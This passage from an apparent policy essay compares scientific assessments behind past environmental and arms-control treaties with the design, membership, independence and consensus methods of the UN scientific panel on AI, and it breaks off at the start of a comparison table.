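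In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined all the earlier measurements, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. It also found that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the Antarctic hole. The models used in the Montreal negotiations had predicted neither result, so they were probably underestimating future losses too. Further studies indicated that the hole would be permanent if governments only stabilised the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for it.

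### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, and its executives said they had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think this explanation leaves out the company's commercial interests. US restrictions on aerosols had left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont's chemists had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

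DuPont stood to gain from international limits on CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also expected strict rules in the United States, and a treaty would at least impose limits on its European competitors.

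The science also influenced DuPont. In June 1986 two of its scientists ran calculations with models and assumptions similar to those in the international assessment. In almost every scenario, continued growth in CFC production led to significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted the scientists' advice that production should stop growing, and in September, three months before formal negotiations began, the company publicly supported international limits.

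The European Community remained the main opponent of controls. Its producers, who strongly influenced their governments, suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. Benedick recalled seeing an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer.

DuPont supported the treaty but still denied that deep cuts were necessary. In March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request that the company stop making CFCs. He wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records that three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs.

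Both scientific findings and political and commercial interests shaped the restrictions on CFCs. Nobody would have thought of restricting CFCs without the work of Molina and Rowland. In 1987, though, scientists could offer only a credible warning, and the agreement also depended on public alarm about the ozone hole, the threat of American regulation and a large producer that stood to gain. The case that science caused the 1990 tightening is stronger. DuPont had had commercial reasons to stop making CFCs since at least 1986, but it set no end date until the evidence changed. Governments, too, had been content with a 50 percent cut until they learned that ozone was already disappearing over their own countries.

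Ozone depletion also had a hidden threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to 2 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone before the seasonal collapses began. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that did not know where the threshold lay almost always failed to cooperate. The governments in Montreal did not know either, but cutting back was much cheaper for them than for the students in the experiments, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

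### Climate: strong consensus, weak limits

In the summer of 1987 Benedick suggested that the United States propose a similar assessment body for climate change. A small and largely self-selected group of scientists had been writing the climate reports. Some Reagan administration officials liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups worried about it for much the same reason. Governments founded the IPCC the following year.

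In the IPCC's first report, in 1990, scientists were certain that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and that this would warm the planet. They could not yet tell whether this warming had begun, because the warming of the previous century was about as large as natural variation could produce. They thought it would take a decade or more to be sure. They also calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60 percent.

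The UN General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and the report probably helped start them. It had much less effect on what governments were willing to promise. The 1992 framework convention aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but developed countries accepted only the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The wording was vague enough for the United States to accept, though it had refused a binding target.

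The scientists have since become much more confident. In 1995 the IPCC saw "a discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it considered human activity very likely to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Yet emissions kept rising for most of that time.

The arguments that blocked stronger limits were mostly about money and fairness. In July 1997, a few months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries from new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. More certainty about the cause of warming would not have answered either objection. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted that year that climate policy would lack the advantages of the ozone case, because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries while its benefits were spread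 widely.

In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the UN panel, Oweke gives climate change as an example of how a balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy can lead to collective action. The example is fair for negotiations, since almost every country joined the framework convention and later the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each sets its own target. It is less convincing for emissions, which have kept rising. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Cheaper solar panels and batteries have probably done more than further scientific certainty to make cuts acceptable.

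### Nuclear tests: experts who agreed too early

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were willing to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, but they disagreed about whether each could catch the other cheating. American officials feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could test in secret, and Soviet officials feared that foreign inspectors would be spies. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, initially refused, saying a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed.

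The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts soon agreed that explosions in the air and the oceans could be detected. Underground tests were much harder to identify because they had to be distinguished from earthquakes.

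The experts knew one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first seismic wave should lift the ground at every distant station, while an earthquake should make the ground drop first at some of them. The method needs clear recordings from several stations, so a larger network could identify smaller tests. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 to identify 90 percent of one-kiloton explosions, each equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT. The British suggested 160 to 170, enough to identify 90 percent of five-kiloton explosions, and everyone accepted this.

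The experts had agreed in seven weeks, but with hardly any data. The only fully contained underground nuclear explosion so far had been an American test of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. The experts also did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

The agreement began to break down within five months. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told the Soviet side that new tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, which meant the proposed network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons instead of five. Soon afterwards an American physicist, Albert Latter, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money finding ways to evade it.

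Much of the new pessimism was mistaken. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Only two of the eight underground tests in the new series had produced enough seismic data to evaluate the network. American experts also assumed that signals from Soviet territory would resemble those from Nevada. In 1960 they thought a magnitude 4.75 tremor meant an explosion of about 20 kilotons. Seismologists later found that it meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carried the waves better.

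In early 1963, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In July the two sides gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests and agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect violations there with its own instruments, and the treaty contained no verification system.

Scientific doubts helped determine what the 1963 treaty covered, but public fear of radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis better explain why governments agreed to a treaty that year. The doubts were also not the only obstacle to a complete ban. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, but governments took almost another thirty years to agree on a complete ban and carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the meantime.

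### Building the monitoring system first

After an unproductive meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, concluded that occasional discussions would never lead to anything concrete. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a permanent Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). The group's task was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for exchanging their data and the centres that would analyse it. It did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable.

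The group worked for twenty years and ran three large trials, mostly with natural earthquakes. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged only short summaries of their readings. In the second, in 1991, they sent full recordings through four experimental data centres, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia. More than 50 countries took part in the third, which began in 1995 and used a single prototype centre. Its staff later passed their software to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna.

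Richards and Zavales think that the treaty's main network of 50 seismic stations will perform much better than experts in 1960 expected of the whole 170-station system. Evidence from Norway also suggests that underground testing was hard to hide. Norway and the United States had built NORSAR, a large group of seismometers in Norway. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had detected every test.

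Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in 1994, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. Because of the scientists' preparation, governments could bargain over a system that was already running in prototype. They still did not reach unanimous agreement. India blocked the text in Geneva, where every member had a veto, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. This was an unusual way to finish a disarmament treaty, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes.

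Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors at the time, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 179 states have ratified.

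The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that rivals could cheat undetected and that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons. Better seismology could partly address the first argument, but not the second. In September 2026, the Russian foreign ministry blamed the treaty's uncertain prospects of entering into force on the positions of several countries, including the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД оценил перспективы вступления в силу запрета на ядерные испытания* (2026).

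Even so, only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. The monitoring system operates even though the treaty is not in force, so any state that tests a weapon can expect the others to find out. That restraint has looked less secure since late 2025, when the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

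### Acid rain: a model at the negotiating table

Sulphur from power stations and factories can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain. According to the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, a newspaper article about the Swedish scientist Svante Odén brought the problem to public attention in October 1967. Scandinavians blamed Britain and the industrial countries of central Europe for acid lakes and dying fish, but those countries questioned how much of the sulphur was theirs.

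From 1977, a joint programme of European governments combined readings from across the continent with weather models. Its scientists produced tables showing how much of each country's sulphur fell at home and how much fell in each of the others. The programme included countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain and became the scientific foundation for a convention on air pollution that governments signed in 1979.

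The convention set no specific limits. In 1985 a group of its members each agreed to reduce their sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent. The uniform target was easy to negotiate but had little to do with where the damage was. Britain and Poland, two of Europe's largest sources of sulphur, did not join the agreement.

For the next protocol, scientists mapped critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the most pollution that can fall on an area each year without likely long-term harm to its natural ecosystems. Thin soil on granite can absorb much less acid than soil rich in lime, so critical loads vary greatly from place to place.

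Suppose a forest can absorb 4 units of sulphur a year but receives 10, of which 6 come from country A, 3 from country B and 1 from its own country. The three countries could remove the extra 6 units in many ways, and a model that includes each country's cost of reducing emissions can find the cheapest. RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, did this for all of Europe. Negotiators used it extensively for the sulphur protocol of 1994, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*.

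Negotiators of the 1994 sulphur protocol aimed to close 60 percent of the gap between sulphur deposition and critical loads, the amounts that ecosystems can absorb without significant harm. The resulting national targets varied widely. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 87 percent from their 1980 level by 2005, and Portugal by 3 percent. Britain, which had not joined the 1985 sulphur protocol, accepted a cut of 80 percent by 2010.

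The model helps explain how governments divided the emission cuts, but not why they agreed to them. West Germany had switched from opposing cuts to supporting them in 1982, when its own forests seemed to be dying. British power companies were replacing coal with natural gas, which contains almost no sulphur, largely because it was cheaper. A later agreement covered several pollutants at once, and IIASA's *The RAINS Model* maintains that governments could not have negotiated it without such a model. The institute is praising its own work, but the claim seems plausible because dozens of delegations could hardly have compared so many combinations by hand.

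### A treaty without a panel, and assessments without a treaty

The campaign against landmines needed no international scientific assessment. Surgeons and aid workers had documented the injuries, and no government seriously disputed that mines went on killing civilians long after wars ended. Governments disagreed about whether armies needed them. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of past wars, which concluded that mines had seldom had much military value. Several senior officers endorsed it. The study was expert evidence on the disputed point, but it came from a humanitarian organisation that wanted a ban.

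In 1996, UN talks on anti-personnel mines produced only modest restrictions, since any participant could block a consensus. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate on their own. In December 1997, 122 of them signed a complete ban, which took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and feel threatened by it, gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

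Governments had plenty of assessments of the world's forests but never agreed on a forest treaty. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has surveyed forests since the 1940s, and in the early 1990s it estimated that more than 15 million hectares of tropical forest had disappeared each year during the previous decade. Leaders of the largest rich economies called for a forest convention in 1990. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that forests were national resources, and that rich countries had cleared their own long ago. At Rio in 1992, governments settled for a non-binding statement of principles. Several UN panels and forums have discussed the subject since then, but the main result was another non-binding text in 2007.

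The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov compared the ozone and forest negotiations and argued that the kind of facts scientists establish matters. Scientists knew how fast forests were shrinking and why, but they knew much less about how deforestation in one country harmed others. Forest loss does affect the global climate, but governments already had separate negotiations for that, and most of the other proven damage was local. A government could therefore accept every figure in the forest surveys and still see no reason to let foreigners decide how it used its land.

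### What the successes shared, and how far AI resembles them

The table sets the evidence at the time of each decision beside what it would cost the countries whose participation mattered most.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Cost for the key countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Credible theory, little proven harm | Low, with gains for some producers | Binding cuts, tightened in 1990 |
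| Sulphur, 1994 | Damage and its sources well measured | Moderate and falling | Binding cuts, different for each country |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Good detection above ground, doubts below | Low, as testing could continue underground | Partial ban |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Good detection underground too | High for some | Complete ban, widely observed but not in force |
| Climate, 1992 | Strong theory, warming not yet attributed to humans | High | Aims without binding cuts |
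| Landmines, 1997 | Harm undisputed, no scientific panel | Low for those that joined | Ban without the largest military powers |
| Forests, 1992 | Losses well measured, less known about harm abroad | High for countries with tropical forests | No treaty |

The outcomes match what countries had to give up more closely than they match the strength of the evidence. The agreements on ozone and sulphur and the 1963 test ban let countries keep most of what they valued, including refrigeration, electricity and the development of new weapons. This pattern rests on only seven well-known decisions, and it is easier to see in hindsight that a country was giving up little. In 1986, European chemical companies did not think the cost of protecting the ozone layer would be low. Still, in none of these cases did scientists persuade a powerful state to give up something it considered essential.

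Scientists helped these negotiations most when they answered a narrow question that the bargaining depended on, such as which countries' sulphur was falling on Sweden or how small a nuclear explosion a monitoring network could detect. Both sides could check the answers with their own instruments. The work also continued for years, so governments could correct early mistakes, as they did with ozone.

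As in the ozone case, a small number of companies make the most advanced AI products, and the worst harms are still predictions. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while advanced AI is the main business of several of its leading developers, and governments also want it for military and economic power. The equivalent of a CFC substitute would have to be a way of building AI that was much safer and almost as useful. If one company led in such methods, it might, like DuPont, welcome rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. Rival governments would then suspect its motives, as the Europeans did.

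The climate comparison is discouraging because AI, like fossil fuel, has uses throughout the economy and could be expensive to restrict. But negotiators would have fewer parties to persuade, since the United States and China have most of the computing power for advanced AI, whereas emissions come from every country. Because computing power is so concentrated, a group of willing states could not simply copy the landmine ban, although their treaty might stigmatise some uses of AI.

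RAINS worked because scientists could measure sulphur in tons and trace it to its source. No comparable unit exists for the danger from an AI system, so scientists could not yet use a similar model to calculate how much each country should contribute. The forest case suggests that evidence of harm within individual countries may not be enough to bring about a treaty. A government may regard job losses in another country as that country's own affair. It has more reason to care about an AI system that could attack computers anywhere, so cross-border harm would be one of the most useful things for the UN panel to document.

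Nuclear testing is the closest match to AI, because it involved military rivals who each feared that the other would cheat. But training an AI model produces no signal like the waves an underground explosion sends through the earth, which other countries can record. The 1958 conference also shows the risk of basing an agreement on a handful of incidents, since the experts had data from a single explosion and new tests undermined their conclusions within months.

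The Group of Scientific Experts is a more promising model. It spent almost two decades testing a monitoring system before treaty negotiations began, though nobody knew then whether they ever would. Governments could give AI experts a similar task now, but they would need a different mandate from the UN panel's, which is limited to reviewing existing research and excludes military AI.

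## Why findings from a UN panel might be accepted by all sides

The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban could check each other's results with their own instruments. Few governments have the experts, the computing power or the access to test the leading AI models, so most have to judge a finding about advanced AI largely by who wrote it and how.

Supporters of the UN panel expect governments to trust it because it is independent. No government or company controls the text, so none should suspect that a rival wrote it. The IPCC, the usual model for the panel, instead relies on involving its member governments, which go through the summary of each report together, line by line, until all of them can accept it.

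### Choosing the members

Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates with published criteria. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must consider these nominations but can reject them all. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, weighing their expertise, the mix of disciplines and the balance of regions and genders, and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so a government could not remove an individual expert.

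The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most the resolution allows. By UN regional group, 15 members come from the Western group (which includes the United States, Canada and Australia), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western group has more than a third of the seats but fewer than a sixth of the UN's member states. Still, about half the members come from developing countries, whose scientists complained of being left out in the IPCC's early years.

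These figures reflect nationality, not where people work. The panel lists Hoda Heidari under Iran and Adji Bousso Dieng under Senegal, but both teach in the United States, Heidari at Carnegie Mellon University and Dieng at Princeton. Such careers are normal in AI research, and shared training may help the members agree. But a government that suspected American influence could cite these careers as evidence.

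### Interests, staff and money

Each member has the legal status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Ressa described further safeguards when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the automatic record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the panel has confidentiality rules, limits its support staff's roles and restricts who can attend meetings or see documents.

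Outsiders cannot easily check whether the panel's members have conflicts of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, so they are not opponents of the idea. They add that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC also operated for more than twenty years without a conflict-of-interest policy. It adopted one in 2011, after an outside review that followed an embarrassing error about how soon Himalayan glaciers would melt.

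The best-known concern is that four members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke adds in the Council on Foreign Relations article that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Other members have different ties. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded the cloud computing company Alibaba Cloud, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.

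Four people cannot push a finding through a panel of 40. The panel's reliance on company evidence is a bigger problem and harder to fix. Tucker and colleagues observe that the report warns about developers testing their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on measurements by developers or people close to them. A panel with no industry employees would have the same problem, because the companies have most of the data.

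Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended a stricter rule that would bar people with current jobs or significant paid work in industry or government from the main expert committee. To draw on companies' knowledge, they proposed a separate industry council and allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such ties but does not exclude anyone for having them.

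Governments also worried about influence from the UN itself. Oweke recalls that UN agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy, and that states were unwilling to have the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies support the panel alone. That office nevertheless coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from several other agencies. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and they report to the panel on content.

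The panel also has to rely on donations, because the resolution provides no new money to support it. Its donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. The resolution calls for contributions to be public, but the report names the donors without giving amounts or conditions. The Fudan article, otherwise full of praise, says that rich countries and a few foundations still provide most of the money for many institutions meant to serve the developing world.

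### Writing the first report

The panel had to invent its own working methods, and it had little time. It first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. Members ranked seven working groups by how well each group's subject suited them. The subjects included the science of AI, economics, security, human rights, child safety and governance. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over its content.

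The members met in person for three days in April in Madrid, where they set up a small editorial team with at least one volunteer from each group. They held more than 60 other meetings online. The resolution does not require outside review, and the panel has not described any for this first report. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts.

The panel also had to decide what would happen if a member strongly objected to a conclusion. Bengio explained that once the report was written, each member could read it in full and decide whether to sign off. The report would record any refusal at the end, but no member could block the majority view. No member refused to sign off.

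According to the report's disclaimer, the result is "a broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This is a weaker claim than it may sound. Suppose a report contains 100 findings and each of 40 members doubts a different one. Every member agrees with 99 of the findings and can honestly sign the report, but 40 findings lack unanimous support, and readers cannot tell which. A negotiator who dislikes a finding could suggest that it is one of the 40.

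Ressa told governments that the need for consensus had pulled the text towards the centre, so they should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If that is right, the findings should be hard to dismiss, because even the least worried members accepted them. But by Bengio's account, the majority can keep a sentence over a member's objection, so some findings may go further than the least worried members would. The panel could settle this by publishing how much support each main finding had.

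The IPCC has more developed ways of showing disagreement. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that IPCC authors try to agree through discussion instead of voting. Where they remain unsure, they use standard terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent. They may also set out rival interpretations. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt similar language, define what it counts as consensus and publish the competing views. They note that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement.

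### How the IPCC commits governments to a text

Governments are involved in an IPCC report from the start. They agree on its outline and, along with observer organisations, nominate the authors. A bureau that the governments elect then chooses among the nominees. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and the authors must respond to every comment. The IPCC's 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C had 91 authors and editors, who dealt with 42,001 comments.

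Government delegates then meet, usually for about a week, to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. They discuss each sentence until no government objects. The lead authors attend and can refuse any change that contradicts the chapters behind the summary. A government can therefore get a sentence softened or removed, but it cannot insert a claim that the research does not support. The delegates accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them.

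IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, works in much the same way. Governments elect the 25 scientists who oversee its assessments, five from each UN region, and approve each summary line by line.

A government that has publicly approved the wording of a finding will struggle to claim later that activists wrote it or that a rival inserted it. Its officials have also studied the text closely enough to argue about it, and some of them later advise ministers. This fits the conclusion of Clark and colleagues that assessments gain influence mostly through the process of making them.

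The process that might win all sides' acceptance is slow and open to obstruction. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and an IPBES assessment at about three. On the IPCC's timetable, a panel that started in 2026 would report in 2032 or 2033, by which time its findings about AI models would be useless. Because governments must approve the text by consensus, a few determined ones can hold up a sentence or have it removed.

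Governments are most likely to contest a panel's findings when the facts matter to a negotiation. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures from an IPCC summary that showed emissions for groups of countries sorted by income. Some feared that other countries would use the figures in the climate talks to argue about who should cut emissions most. The figures stayed in the longer report, which far fewer officials read. With AI, governments might fight just as hard over a sentence saying which country's models had failed safety tests.

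### The 2018 dispute over a single verb

Governments can decline to act on findings they have approved. As part of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, they asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC's member governments approved the report's summary by consensus in October 2018. The summary found that keeping warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030.

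Two months later, governments met in Katowice, Poland, for the yearly climate conference. Small island states and most other countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. American officials said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. They had likewise declared in Incheon that approving the summary did not commit the United States to its findings. Because the conference also decides by consensus, the four countries blocked the sentence welcoming the report. The final text, a week later, welcomed only the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use the report.

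When an IPCC delegation approves a summary, it accepts the text as a fair account of the research but does not promise that its government will act. The government may send different people with different instructions to the treaty talks. Approval still narrowed the dispute in Katowice, where delegates argued about a verb and did not reopen the summary. However, approval does not guarantee that a government will stay in the IPCC. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave both the IPCC and IPBES.

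### Why governments have no say over the panel's text

When states negotiated the UN panel in 2025, developing countries wanted something closer to the IPCC. In a statement on 14 March, the Group of 77 and China (2025), the bloc that Oweke represented, called for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau that states would elect, and working groups in which independent scientists would write the assessments. The bloc argued that the panel needed clear roles for both governments and experts to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Richer countries opposed giving governments any such role.

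The compromise shifted between drafts. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the version of 19 March, in which the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40. By 15 May, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the text had a single panel of 40 and a new "Plenary on AI", where governments would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. Governments would also have elected half of the 20-person committee that appointed the panel's members.

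In June, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, criticised a newer draft for giving states more control over appointments, but the developing countries' bloc still could not support that draft. The final resolution, in August, contained neither the plenary nor the appointment committee. Governments can still nominate candidates, vote on the list and hold up to two sessions a year with the co-chairs, but none of this gives them any control over the text of the panel's reports.

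Morse and colleagues suggested a way to involve governments without the IPCC's delays. Their design included a council of 40 member states, including the leading AI countries. Experts would write the annual report, and the council would try to approve it by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Changing the wording would also require a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. An outvoted state could record its dissent in a footnote.

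Under this plan, no single government could have blocked a report, and the footnotes would have shown negotiators which findings each country rejected. But 14 states voting together could have blocked the report. The plan also protected scientists less than the IPCC does, because 27 governments could have rewritten a sentence against the experts' advice.

Nearly all governments have praised the panel's independence since they gave up control of its text, but they want different things from the panel. At the June briefing, France called complete independence an absolute prerequisite and urged the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. India wanted it to keep strictly to its mandate, give equal attention to the benefits of AI and stay away from policy. Russia asked for a politically neutral text that covered only non-military uses. Pakistan and Uganda were more worried about pressure from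 large technology companies.

Some governments also wanted advice that the panel is not allowed to give. China hoped for practical recommendations, and the Group of 77 asked which recommendations the panel was considering. Bengio answered that it makes none, because recommendations would quickly politicise it. In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union asked how the panel would stay within its mandate when telling governments that a finding clearly called for action.

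Early reactions to the July report were warm. The European Union's statement to the Geneva meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, said that the panel's findings had already made an important contribution. The Fudan article praised the experts for reaching a high degree of consensus in a short time. But the report required nothing of Europe or China, so it was easy to praise. A better test would be their reaction to a finding that made one of them look careless or supported limits on something it wanted to build.

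### Whether the panel can be universal without the United States

The panel is formally universal, in that any UN member state can nominate experts and question the co-chairs. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members, although their government voted against the list that included them. UN bodies often go ahead despite a powerful state's objections, and requiring every government's support would give each one a veto.

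A treaty on advanced AI needs more than this. In the example of two states in a race, a public assessment helped because each government could see that the other accepted it. The panel cannot have that effect between China and the United States if Washington rejects the panel. An accurate report might still convince Beijing that the danger was real, but it would not reassure Beijing that Washington agreed and would hold back too.

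The United States objected to the panel's mandate before the panel had made any findings. It could therefore accept some of the same facts from another source, such as its own agencies or companies. If China accepted them from the panel, the two governments would share a factual basis without relying on the same institution. This would be less convincing than a joint endorsement, because each government could later claim that the findings it had accepted were slightly different.

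American policy may also change. The members' terms end in February 2029, about three weeks after the next presidential inauguration. If the Assembly keeps the panel going, a new administration could support a new list of experts without reversing the earlier vote. That is a long wait in this field, though, and the panel will have published most of its first-term work by then.

### The International AI Safety Report

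The older *International AI Safety Report* covers some of the same topics as the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio also chairs the report. Its mandate is narrower than the panel's, covering what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage them, but leaving out most of the benefits. Like the panel, it does not recommend policies.

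The first full edition came out in January 2025. Bommasani counts 96 experts among its authors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The advisers could comment on drafts, but the writers kept control of the content. They drew on more than peer-reviewed research, which can lag well behind the technology, and judged each source by its originality, its impact and how openly it described its methods and limitations.

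More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which appeared on 3 February 2026, nine days before the UN panel's members began their terms. The team had published two shorter updates the previous autumn, because a yearly report was too slow to keep up with new models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, provides the secretariat.

The report has the expertise and speed that negotiators would want, but a weaker claim to represent the world. Most countries had no part in choosing its advisers, and one government hosts its staff. This might not matter much for a treaty that depended mainly on a few AI powers, as long as those powers supported the report. China continued to take part in the second edition, published in 2026. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, so leaving the UN out of an assessment is not enough to win American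 support.

In August 2024, before states had agreed to create the UN panel, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and other researchers from several institutions proposed dividing the work between a UN process and an independent scientific report. The UN process would cover a wide range of issues with broad participation by governments, while the report would concentrate on the risks of the most advanced systems. The researchers doubted that one body could be both inclusive enough for the whole UN and quick enough to keep up with advanced AI.

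Governments now have something like this arrangement, but without a clear boundary. The UN panel also covers advanced AI, and Tucker and colleagues think it gives catastrophic risks too much space compared with the harms of existing systems. At the June briefing, Britain asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the safety report. The panel already cites the report's 2026 edition on the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late.

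Some overlap could help, because two groups that reach the same conclusion separately are more convincing than one. But these two groups share a chair, Bengio, and rely on much of the same research, so a government that distrusted his views on AI risk would have the same complaint about both.

Bommasani would give part of the job to scientists who have no government mandate. Bommasani considers the safety report the best available summary of the evidence, but sees helping a scientific community reach agreement as a separate task, and proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise it. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it could show what a large part of the field thinks. But the conference depends heavily on industry money, and governments would have taken no part in the process.

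### What each body could offer negotiators

The IPCC and the two AI assessments give governments very different roles.

| | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
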